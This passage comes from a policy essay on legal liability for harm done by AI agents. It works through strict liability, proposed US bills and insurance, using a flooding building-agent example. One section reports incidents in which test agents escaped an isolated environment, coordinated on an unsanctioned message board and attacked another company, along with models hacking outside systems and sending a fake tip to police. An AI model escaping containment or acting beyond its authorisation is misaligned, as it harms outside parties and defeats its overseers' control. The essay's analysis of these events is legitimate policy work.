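One objection to strict liability is that developers would pay for the harm their agents do to outsiders but receive nothing for the good. Suppose the agent with the interlock also notices leaking pipes and prevents 1,500 floods a year that nobody else would have caught. Neighbours gain $7.5 million from the prevented floods and lose $5 million from the open valves. If the developer's profit before damages is $4 million, strict liability turns it into a $1 million loss. If the developer then withdrew the agent, the neighbours as a group would be $2.5 million a year worse off.

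The developer might survive by charging $1 more a run, but customers in some markets wouldn't pay the increase. Herbosch's exception for AI that brings large benefits to outsiders would answer the objection, and it is sensible for an agent that detects epidemics, for example. But to apply it to the building agent, a court would have to estimate how many floods the agent had prevented, and the parties would hire the experts whom strict liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

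Another objection is that the developer would pay for other people's carelessness. Suppose the developer warns a manager that the agent often fails with old valves, and the manager runs it on them anyway with nobody watching. Herbosch's other exception, for a deployer's informed and voluntary decisions, seems right if the manager can pay. Otherwise the neighbour is left with a claim against an insolvent company, so it would be better for the neighbour to collect from the developer, who could then recover the money from the manager.

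Critics also doubt that insurers can price the risk, and this doubt is much more reasonable for harms that strike many victims at once than for floods. A developer that expects 1,000 floods a year will usually have between about 940 and 1,060, so insurers can probably price that risk.

The broadest objection is that the law needs no special rule for AI. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues that new technologies tend to produce wonder, then fear, then hasty statutes. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), he warns that such statutes lock in early designs and go out of date, and that large companies end up shaping the rules to suit themselves. He thinks judges can apply general rules on harm, contract and fraud to AI, adjusting them case by case as they did for earlier inventions.

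His warning applies well to a statute that defines dangerous AI by the amount of computing used to train it, because that figure may mean little in a few years. It applies less well to strict liability itself, since section 20 is one of the general rules he wants to preserve. Judges also need cases before they can adjust the law. A claim over a $5,000 flood rarely reaches an appeals court, and larger claims often settle first, as *Garcia* did. The Institute for Law & AI told the US Senate that existing law would work well in some respects, but that courts, which can decide only the case before them, may respond slowly and leave victims uncompensated.

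The case for strict liability seems strongest where an agent physically harms a third party through an action that neither its developer nor its deployer wanted. The victim had no say in the agent's use, and the companies can spread the cost. The case seems weakest for a customer's financial loss, which a contract can allocate. A legislature could adopt strict liability for these physical harms and leave customers' financial losses to contracts and defect claims.

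### The 2026 break-ins and the administration's answer

Most of the recent American bills respond to incidents in which agents broke into other organisations' computers. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it was testing had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the evaluation group METR later found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them carried out the attack. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that AI companies have disclosed several cases of models hacking outside systems, including government websites.

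These cases expose a gap in existing law. The main US hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to get when an agent acts on its own. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Weil's concern that an agent might do something criminal by human standards without anybody being legally responsible for it. A victim could still sue the developer in negligence for poor containment. But the victim's loss would probably be the cost of investigating and repairing the breach, and the economic loss rule could bar the claim.

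The Trump administration thinks existing liability law will work better than new rules. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, takes this view, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Donald Trump has said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force warned companies to report incidents at once and remedy any harm, and threatened unspecified consequences.

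Bessent's sentence fits strict liability much better than existing law, which holds creators liable for what they build only if somebody proves carelessness or a defect. Eastland reports that legal experts doubt existing cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough. Ben Hayum, of the Center for a New American Security, told her it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for their instructions. The administration hasn't endorsed a bill that would settle this. *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, by the law firm Leake & Andersson, says it is unclear whether the administration would support even the AI LEAD Act, which mostly restates product liability law.

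### Six proposals compared

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act (*Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development Act*) in September 2025. A year later, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced a narrower bill on hacking, the AI Agent Accountability Act. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, according to Targeted News Service). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes a December draft, the SAFE AI Act, which combines liability with government evaluators inside AI companies. That draft is probably the full version of the outline in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

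The Future of Life Institute published two model bills for state legislatures in July 2026. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act) would impose strict liability for disasters. *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* would apply each state's product liability law to the most powerful models.

| Proposal | Who pays | For which harms | What the claimant must prove | Status |
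|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | The developer, and sometimes the deployer | Injury, damage to other property, financial and reputational loss, distress | Careless design or warnings, a broken promise, or an unreasonably dangerous defect | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and users | Hacking by agents | Reckless design or reckless deployment | Announced September 2026 |
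| CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm that agents cause, including to third parties | The harm and its cause, with reasonable care no defence | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers | Harm from models' unintended actions against third parties | The unintended action and the harm | Discussion draft, December 2026 |
| ARCH Act | All developers of frontier models that contributed | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or over $1 billion of property damage in a year | That the model caused the harm | Model state bill, July 2026 |
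| AI as a product | Developers, distributors and deployers, by contribution | Whatever the state's product law covers | A defect | Model state bill, July 2026 |

### What the AI LEAD Act would settle

The AI LEAD Act would settle whether an agent is a product, but it would reject the neighbour's argument that a bad run is a manufacturing defect. It defines a system's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors" and the selection of training data. An occasional open valve would thus count as part of the design, as would the poor data that Herbosch wants to treat as a manufacturing defect. Drug & Device Law (2025), a blog by lawyers who defend manufacturers, notes that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects.

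The bill nearly copies the malfunction rule in section 3 of the 1998 Restatement, so a court could infer a defect from the kind of accident that happened. But the inference applies only to the claim for careless design, which also requires proof that the developer lacked reasonable care, and not to the strict liability claim, where the developer's care is irrelevant. If a neighbour were flooded despite the interlock, a court could infer a defect and the neighbour could still lose because the developer had been careful. If Congress wants the inference to help such people, it should extend it to the strict liability claim.

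The bill covers a broad list of harms, including financial losses that tort law usually does not compensate, but only individuals, groups of individuals and government lawyers may sue. PocketOS and Hugging Face are companies, so they seem to have no claim, although one heading in the bill refers to harm to businesses. A person who rented a car through PocketOS's software and lost money would be better placed to sue than PocketOS.

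The bill would hold deployers liable as developers if they substantially modify the system or intentionally misuse it. Deployers would also be liable if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, though they could then try to recover the money from it. Otherwise the court would have to drop them from the case. This would protect a small property manager, but also a careless one, unless the neighbour brings a separate negligence claim under state law. The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could give stronger protection. It would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, so a developer could no longer rely on a cap equal to a few months' fees. According to Durbin and Hawley's summary, the bill would apply to any lawsuit begun after enactment, even if the harm happened earlier.

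### How the other proposals limit liability

Of the six, only the ARCH Act's text removes both fault and defect as requirements for liability. It declares that developing, training and releasing a frontier model is abnormally dangerous, so no court would have to apply section 20. Its findings rely on the risk that care can't remove, but they replace the common-usage condition with the fact that only a few companies profit from the activity. The bill also bars developers from arguing that a model acted "unexpectedly or contrary to its design", which goes further than California's ban on blaming an autonomous AI. Deployers and users are exempt, though they remain liable under other laws.

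The Act limits liability only by the size of the harm. The building agent's $20 million of floods is 2% of the $1 billion threshold, so the neighbours would get nothing under the Act. If one frontier model ran more than fifty products that each did this much damage, the total would pass $1 billion and every flooded household might have a claim, although no single flood would be any different. A threshold also seems at odds with the theory of strict liability. Someone who carries out blasting pays for even one cracked wall, because the activity is dangerous whether or not a particular accident is large. The high threshold presumably exists to win votes by sparing companies from everyday claims, but it confines the Act to disasters in which a developer may be unable to pay anyway.

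The ARCH Act covers models trained with more than about 10^26 arithmetic operations, a bracketed figure that each state could change. Some clauses, including the one on models whose weights the developer has released, use the term "high-capability AI model", which the bill never defines. A state would need to fix this before enacting the bill.

The Institute's other model bill still requires a defect. It treats the developer of a frontier model as its manufacturer, and courts must consider human control mechanisms, security protocols and testing before release when deciding whether the model was defective. This would help a claimant in a state whose courts doubt that software is a product, but it would do little for the victim of a flood caused by an agent with good safeguards.

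Hawley's bill on agents could require claimants to prove more than existing law does. Roll Call says it would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, which is harder to prove than negligence. Stanciuc describes the test as a failure to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills, which sounds more like negligence. The difference would matter to Hugging Face, because a developer that believed its test environment was sealed may have been careless without being reckless. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, adds that the bill would make operators and developers criminally as well as civilly liable for hacking. At the hearing, Hawley called agents a product and said their makers should be responsible for significant damage. Paul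 Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified that centuries-old liability principles are flexible enough to apply to agents, but also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

Trahan's CLAIM Act and the SAFE AI Act come closer to what a flooded neighbour needs. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, and Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. That second feature alone wouldn't distinguish it from section 402A, which also applies regardless of the seller's care but requires a defect. The 1,000 neighbours flooded despite the interlock would benefit only if the final bill clearly dropped the defect requirement too.

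The SAFE AI Act limits liability to unintended actions, which fits the open valve and excludes cases where a manager orders the agent to empty the roof tank. But the drafters will have to say whose intention counts. A developer that knew about the 40 bad runs in 10,000 and sold the agent anyway might argue that it had accepted them as part of the design. The bill should state that knowing about or tolerating a harmful action doesn't make it intended.

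Other drafts would create a duty of care, which is closer to negligence. The Trump America AI Act would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that combines a duty of care with power to block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, the draft could cancel a state's strict liability statute for AI and leave victims to prove carelessness.

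MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* reports that bills in Illinois and New York would treat AI as a product, while other states have proposed protecting companies that follow a recognised risk management framework. The proposed federal AI LEAD Act takes a middle course. Breaking a safety rule would make a system defective, but complying with one wouldn't prove it safe. This bill and the other federal proposals will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

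## What each rule gives developers reason to do

The bills before Congress differ mainly in what a victim must prove, but any of them would also change what developers do before any harm occurs. A developer can reduce harm by taking more care, such as testing the agent and fitting an interlock, or by running the agent less often. Economists call these the level of care and the level of activity. Shavell (1980) showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* that liability rules affect the two differently.

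One of his examples is driving. Even careful drivers hit some pedestrians, and more driving means more accidents. Under negligence, a careful driver never pays for those accidents, so she has no reason to consider them when deciding whether to take a trip, and she may go out on a whim. Under strict liability she would pay for them, so she would drive carefully and also skip trips worth less to her than the expected harm. In theory a court could treat a pointless trip as careless, but it would have to know what each trip was worth to the driver.

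Companies respond to liability rules through their prices. Under negligence, Shavell's careful taxi drivers charge fares that leave out the harm to pedestrians, so people take too many taxis. The argument for strict liability is simplest when only the injurer can prevent the accident. If pedestrians could also avoid harm by walking less, strict liability would weaken their reason to do so. The neighbour's situation is close to the simple case, which Shavell illustrates with examples such as a water main that floods the basement of a house.

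### The valve under each rule

Suppose first that the interlock works well and costs $6 million a year. Under a rule that requires a defect, a developer that leaves it out pays for all 4,000 floods, because each neighbour can show that the interlock would probably have prevented theirs. The interlock is also the cheapest choice under strict liability without a defect requirement, at $11 million a year including damages.

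The rules differ in who bears the remaining $5 million of harm, which is $5 a run. Under the defect rule the neighbours bear it, so the developer can leave it out of the price. Suppose a manager whose pipes need flushing every two weeks has them flushed weekly, because each extra run is worth $3 more to him than its price. That run does an average of $5 of damage downstairs, so it causes a net loss of $2. Strict liability would add the $5 to the price, and the manager would cancel the run. If 100,000 runs a year were like this one, cancelling them would save $200,000. That is small beside the $5 million, so in this case strict liability mostly changes who bears the loss.

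The rules differ more if the interlock blocks too many good runs and only the software check is reasonable. The check cuts the risk of a flood by less than half, so no neighbour can prove that its absence caused their flood. The developer saves $2 million a year by leaving it out and pays no damages. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, writes that an injurer whose probability of having caused the harm always stays below 50% has "no motive to reduce risk".

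The table gives the developer's yearly cost, including safeguards and damages. It assumes that every neighbour with a valid claim recovers damages and that customers who lose money from blocked runs pay the developer that much less.

| Reasonable safeguard | What the developer fits | Defect required | Strict liability | Proportional damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interlock | Nothing | $20 million | $20 million | $15 million |
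| Interlock | Check | $14.5 million | $14.5 million | $9.5 million |
| Interlock | Interlock | $6 million | $11 million | $6 million |
| Check only | Nothing | $0 | $20 million | $7.5 million |
| Check only | Check | $2 million | $14.5 million | $2 million |
| Check only | Interlock | $16 million | $21 million | $16 million |

Proportional damages give the developer a good reason to spend the $2 million, because they charge it for exactly the harm that the missing check causes.

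### Precautions that courts miss and claims that nobody brings

A court can require only the precautions it knows about. Shavell notes in his survey that negligence therefore gives no reason to take a precaution that a court can't observe, whereas strict liability does. Suppose all the floods happen in buildings with old valves. Fitting interlocks only in those buildings would cost $800,000 a year, counting blocked runs. Under strict liability, this would cut the developer's total cost from $14.5 million with the check to $5.8 million, so the developer would have reason to look for the pattern itself. Under the defect rule, it has much less reason to look unless it expects a neighbour's expert to find the pattern. Many choices in training an agent are similarly hard for outsiders to see.

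The table is also based on everyone with a good claim collecting, which is unlikely for claims of $5,000. If fewer than about 27% of the flooded neighbours recovered, a developer under the defect rule would do best by fitting nothing, even if a workable interlock existed. It would fit the interlock only if at least 32% recovered. Under strict liability the share would have to be higher, about 53%, because the interlock would reduce the developer's damages without ending them. More people would probably claim under strict liability, since they wouldn't need an expert on design, but nobody knows whether enough would. Shavell suggests raising damages to make up for missing claims, so that if half the victims recover, each receives double. US courts sometimes award more than the harm, but usually to punish bad conduct.

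Dividing strict liability between companies can also weaken the incentives it creates. Suppose the company that builds the agent pays 40% of the damages and its model supplier pays the rest. The builder's yearly cost is $8 million with no safeguard, $7 million with the check and $8 million with the interlock, so it installs only the check. The two companies could solve this by agreeing to share the cost of the interlock. If they don't, a negligence rule does better in Shavell's model, because a careless company is liable for all the damages when the other company has been careful.

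### Testing less and recording less

Under the defect rule, a developer may prefer not to know its flood rate. A test that finds the problem with old valves gives neighbours evidence that the developer knew of the danger, as claims about Google's internal research helped the claimant in *Garcia*. Holding the developer to what it should have known solves this only if the court can tell how much testing was enough. Shavell notes that excusing injurers for unforeseeable accidents gives them less reason to learn about risks. Strict liability removes this excuse, so a developer would willingly pay $5,000 for 10,000 test runs that might save it millions.

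Strict liability gives a developer no similar reason to publish what it finds, since people who never learn that an agent caused their flood won't claim compensation. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) showed that the availability of public reports of harm from medical devices substantially affects how likely litigation is. They used the fact that between 1999 and 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put some reports for 100 categories of device into an undisclosed database. A developer would expect publishing its harm rates to affect litigation too, so voluntary publication is unlikely to be enough.

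A developer's incentive to keep logs depends on the average chance that the missing safeguard would have prevented the harm. If the check is the only reasonable safeguard, that chance is 37.5%. Every claim then fails without logs, but with logs 1,500 neighbours can prove that the check would have protected them, which costs the developer $7.5 million. If the missing safeguard is the interlock, the average chance is 75%. All 4,000 neighbours then win without logs, and keeping logs saves the developer $5 million by identifying the 1,000 floods that would have happened anyway. Developers therefore have most reason to avoid logging when the missing safeguards would have helped, but only modestly.

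A duty to keep logs would largely solve this. If every run left a good record, a developer without the check would face $7.5 million in claims and would therefore add it. Developers have less to hide under strict liability, but a neighbour still has to prove that the agent left the valve open, which is harder when the log is missing. Yao's proposal to let courts assume that missing logs would have counted against the developer would therefore help under either rule.

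### Giving up usefulness to look predictable

Developers may also take more care than is worthwhile if they don't know exactly what a court will demand, because falling slightly short could cost them the whole award. In his survey, Shavell derives this result for negligence when courts make mistakes in judging care. With agents, this excess care is likely to include making them deterministic, because an agent that responds the same way to the same input is easier to defend in court, even if it is no safer.

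Suppose a developer with the interlock can set the temperature to zero. This would prevent 100 of the remaining 1,000 floods and $500,000 in damage, but the agent would also give up on one job in 200. Managers would have to pay a plumber $200 for each of these 5,000 failed jobs, or $1 million in total, so the change isn't worth making. Under strict liability the developer would leave the setting alone, if customers noticed the failures and paid less for a worse agent. If a court treated random sampling as a defect in itself, the developer might face $5 million in claims and would probably make the change. A rule aimed at the harm therefore seems better than one aimed at the randomness.

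### Moving the blame to users and deployers

An approval prompt costs a developer almost nothing, but it costs managers $3 million a year in staff time. If caretakers catch only 5% of the open valves, it prevents $1 million of damage a year. The developer may still want the prompt because it can shift liability to managers. Suppose half the neighbours recover and juries put 40% of the blame on the manager whose caretaker approved the shutdown. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, a developer with the prompt but no interlock would pay $5.7 million a year instead of $10 million. The $6 million interlock would then no longer be worth buying.

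*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly describes current law as exposing the person who approves the last step but not the designer of the component that caused the error. Drawing on Shavell's work, it warns that a party with no exposure will invest too little in preventing harm. Strict liability would stop the approval prompt from protecting the developer against the neighbour's claim. But if the law let the developer recover from a manager who had knowingly accepted the risk, developers would argue that every tap on "approve" was a knowing acceptance, so courts should require better evidence than the tap.

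A developer can also use its contract to make the manager cover any damages. This need not make the developer less careful if the manager knows the flood rate. An agent without an interlock causes $20 of damage a run and one with it causes $5, so the manager would pay an extra $6 for the interlock. But managers rarely know the rate for a particular agent. Shavell makes the same point about restaurants. If diners know only the average risk of food poisoning, no restaurant can charge more for a clean kitchen, so all of them take too little care.

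Contracts may not fully protect developers either. In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that its agents could expose it to large and unpredictable claims and that its contract protections were uncertain, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. The AI LEAD Act would further weaken developers' contract protections.

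### Developers that can't pay and benefits they can't charge for

Liability has little effect on a company that would go bankrupt anyway. A developer might have $10 million for safeguards and damages and be unable to raise its price because of competition. Under strict liability, its total bill would be $11 million even with the interlock, so it would lose everything whatever it did and have no reason to install it. Under the defect rule, it could buy the interlock for $6 million, owe nothing more and keep $4 million. Shavell's survey finds more generally that a negligence rule still gives injurers reason to take care when they have somewhat less money than the harm they might cause, because taking care frees them from liability.

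He discusses several remedies. The law can make a richer company liable if it has some control over a poorer one's conduct, which for agents would often mean the model supplier. It can bar companies with too few assets, though this also excludes small firms whose products would do more good than harm. Or it can require liability insurance, which works best when the insurer can see how careful the company is.

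Activity levels are harder to compare when an agent also benefits outsiders. If the agent spots leaks, as in the earlier example, each run does the neighbours $7.50 of good and $5 of harm, so the manager's extra run, worth $3 to him, should go ahead. He would make that run under the defect rule but not under strict liability. The defect rule gets this right partly by luck, because it doesn't match the harm it leaves unpaid to the good an agent does, and some agents do outsiders no good at all.

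### Insurance and Geistfeld's objection

Companies usually insure against liability, and the policy affects how careful they are. Under strict liability, if an insurer set the developer's premium at the average cost of the building agent's floods, it would charge about $20 million a year without safeguards and $5 million with the interlock. The developer would save $15 million by spending $6 million on the interlock. If the insurer couldn't tell whether the interlock was there, it would have to charge the same either way, and the developer would gain nothing by fitting one. For this reason, insurers often leave part of each loss with the customer. Insurers may find agents easier to check than most risks because they can run a copy thousands of times before setting the premium.

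Insurers will press for a safeguard only if leaving it out would cost them money, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which asks whether insurers could act as regulators of the most advanced AI. Under the defect rule, no insurer would ask for the software check, because nobody could win a claim over its absence. The paper adds that insurance against harm to others usually weakens the incentive to be careful more than insurance against one's own losses does. Someone with health insurance still doesn't want to break a leg, but a developer doesn't suffer the damage its agent does to someone else's property.

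Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues against strict liability for AI companies, which many scholars favour because they think defects in AI will be too hard to prove. Accident victims often have insurance, such as health insurance, so a company's liability policy pays for injuries that other policies already cover. The public pays for both, because companies pass on the cost of liability in their prices. Strict liability would greatly increase this duplication. Even if it made AI safer, the people it was meant to protect would be worse off unless the gain in safety exceeded the extra cost of insurance.

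The objection is weaker for floods than for injuries. A home insurer that pays the neighbour can usually reclaim the money from whoever is liable, so the neighbour isn't paid twice. In injury cases, American courts often let people recover medical bills that their health insurer has already paid. The neighbour also has to pay for home insurance, and making a claim may bring a deductible and a higher premium. The manager, not the neighbour, pays the developer's higher price, unless the manager passes it on by raising the rent.

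Moving money through the courts is still expensive, even if nobody is paid twice. Shavell's survey cites estimates that lawyers, courts and the parties' time cost a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Where the interlock works, strict liability moves an extra $5 million a year to neighbours but saves only $200,000 through better behaviour. If only the check is reasonable, strict liability saves a net $5.5 million but moves $12.5 million to do it, so on incentives alone it is worthwhile only if moving a dollar costs less than 44 cents. Proportional damages achieve the same saving with far fewer payments, because a developer that fits the check owes nothing more. The best argument for strict liability in these cases is therefore compensation, unless it also leads developers to take precautions that courts would miss.

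In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue defends strict liability for some kinds of AI, arguing that under certain conditions it deters harm better than negligence and encourages safer innovation. He would reduce the cost of claims with a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation, in which officials award fixed amounts and victims give up their claims under state tort law. Such a scheme would suit a small claim, such as one for $5,000 of flood damage, much better than a lawsuit would.

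### What insurers now cover

Until recently, most business insurance policies didn't mention AI, so they covered it by default. More than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is still in such policies, according to a report cited in Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, whose standard forms most American liability insurers start from, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes the three exclusion forms and quotes a lawyer who says that insurers are increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use them.

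| Form | Policy it changes | What it excludes if generative AI is involved |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General business liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General business liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Liability for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

Lyons (2026) reports in *Arising Out of AI?* that the forms define generative AI broadly, as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, including text and code. The building agent's commands are text, so it probably qualifies. A property manager whose policy includes CG 40 47, or a developer whose policy includes CG 35 08, might therefore have no cover for the neighbour's flood. The exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, and Lyons expects disputes about how far that phrase reaches.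 If the agent sends the right command but the valve jams, the insurer and the policyholder will each have an argument about whether the exclusion applies.

Cyber insurance, which covers losses such as those from hacking, has a different gap. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that most cyber insurers are clarifying their policies rather than adding exclusions. But these policies usually require a security event, such as unauthorised access, and an agent can cause a loss using access that its owner deliberately gave it. Some insurers may treat a costly decision by an agent "acting as designed" as outside the policy. If a developer argues in court that the open valve was within the agent's design, its cyber insurer could use the same argument to deny cover. Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL sell separate cover for specific AI failures,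 such as false outputs or a model that performs worse than promised.

Insurers worry most about one fault that affects many customers at once. The April update, for example, raised the flood rate in every building on the same day. Lyons describes an inspection system that passes an entire production run of faulty goods, so one error leads to thousands of identical claims. In its filing, Anthropic warns that a catastrophic incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer and perhaps of the whole industry (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Smaller risks are a problem too. *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (Tufts Now, 2026) reports that the largest AI companies are struggling to buy as much cover as they want.

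Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, consider such fears exaggerated. They point out that cyber insurance also began with tiny amounts of cover and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States alone. (Claims Journal quotes a Munich Re estimate of nearly $15 billion for the whole world, so at least one figure is wrong, but the market is large either way.) They expect AI cover to develop similarly and want courts to consider each kind of harm separately. Their prediction seems reasonable for a building agent, whose accidents are small, frequent and measurable, but much less reasonable for the disasters Anthropic describes.

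As insurers exclude AI from more policies, people harmed by AI agents face a greater risk that nobody can pay them. Losing coverage could make developers either more or less careful. A large developer without insurance bears every loss itself and has more reason to be careful, while a small one may count on bankruptcy to escape its losses. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the retreat also wastes an opportunity, because lower premiums for safer companies could turn good safety practices into industry standards.

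### Whether liability drives useful products off the market

The best evidence that liability can drive useful products away comes from medical implants. Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with its product. Patients with the implants sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had far more money. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants soon targeted silicone suppliers too, and suppliers began to withdraw from the whole implant market, including products that nobody had complained about.

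In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) measured the effect by comparing US patents for implants with those for other medical devices before and after 1990. They used patents applied for between 1985 and 1995 and left out jaw and breast implants. Implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990, which makes a coincidence less likely. Implant patenting by American firms also fell relative to that of foreign firms, which had easier access to foreign suppliers. This suggests that the loss of supplies caused the decline, rather than a general fear of implants.

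Galasso and Luo found no fall in the suppliers' own polymer patents, even at DuPont. Implants were a small part of the suppliers' business, so they lost little by leaving, while implant makers lost a material they needed. Galasso and Luo estimated that the lost devices were worth at least $4.1 billion a year, but did not weigh this against the injuries those devices might have caused. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that took no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later.

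The researchers expect the same problem where large companies supply a general-purpose input to many small innovators, harms are hard to predict, and the small firms may go bankrupt. They mention AI as a natural example. Model suppliers sell one product to thousands of companies, but agents are a much bigger part of their business than implants were of DuPont's. Model suppliers therefore seem more likely to forbid particular uses, such as operating valves or dosing drugs, than to stop selling to agent builders altogether. They can also retrain their models to make agents safer, whereas DuPont had much less influence over the design of a jaw implant. Liability might therefore make suppliers more careful and less likely to withdraw than it did in the 1990s.

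Lawsuits against the makers themselves seem to do less damage. Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. Major groups of lawsuits lasted about seven years on average, and during that time the companies being sued were about 40% less likely to apply for FDA approval of a new product in the same category. Their applications in other categories did not fall, their patenting did not slow, and new products recovered soon after the litigation ended. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were also safer than earlier ones.

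A seven-year slowdown would be very long for AI, where companies release new models every few months. AI may not face the same delay, because developers can add software checks without a regulator's approval. But litigation will probably still delay some changes. Galasso and Luo report that lawyers advise caution about redesigning a product during litigation because claimants may use the change as evidence that the old design was defective.

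Earlier research doesn't support a general claim that liability stops innovation. A 1993 study by Viscusi and Moore, which Galasso and Luo review, found that large American companies with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research. That is a correlation, and riskier industries may do more research for other reasons. Galasso and Luo's 2017 study found that medical device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' liability, perhaps because doctors had less reason to buy safer equipment. Neither study compares strict liability with a rule that requires a defect, so they don't show which would be better for AI.

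The evidence is more useful for deciding which company should be liable. Companies that could make their own products safer did so and kept inventing, while suppliers with little control over the product left the market. For agents, that supports exempting a model supplier that merely sells access and holding liable the company that connects the model to the valve. The exemption could leave victims uncompensated if the company that built the agent can't pay. Vitek's patients sued its supplier, DuPont, because Vitek was bankrupt, and a neighbour flooded by a failed start-up's agent would have the same reason to sue the model supplier.
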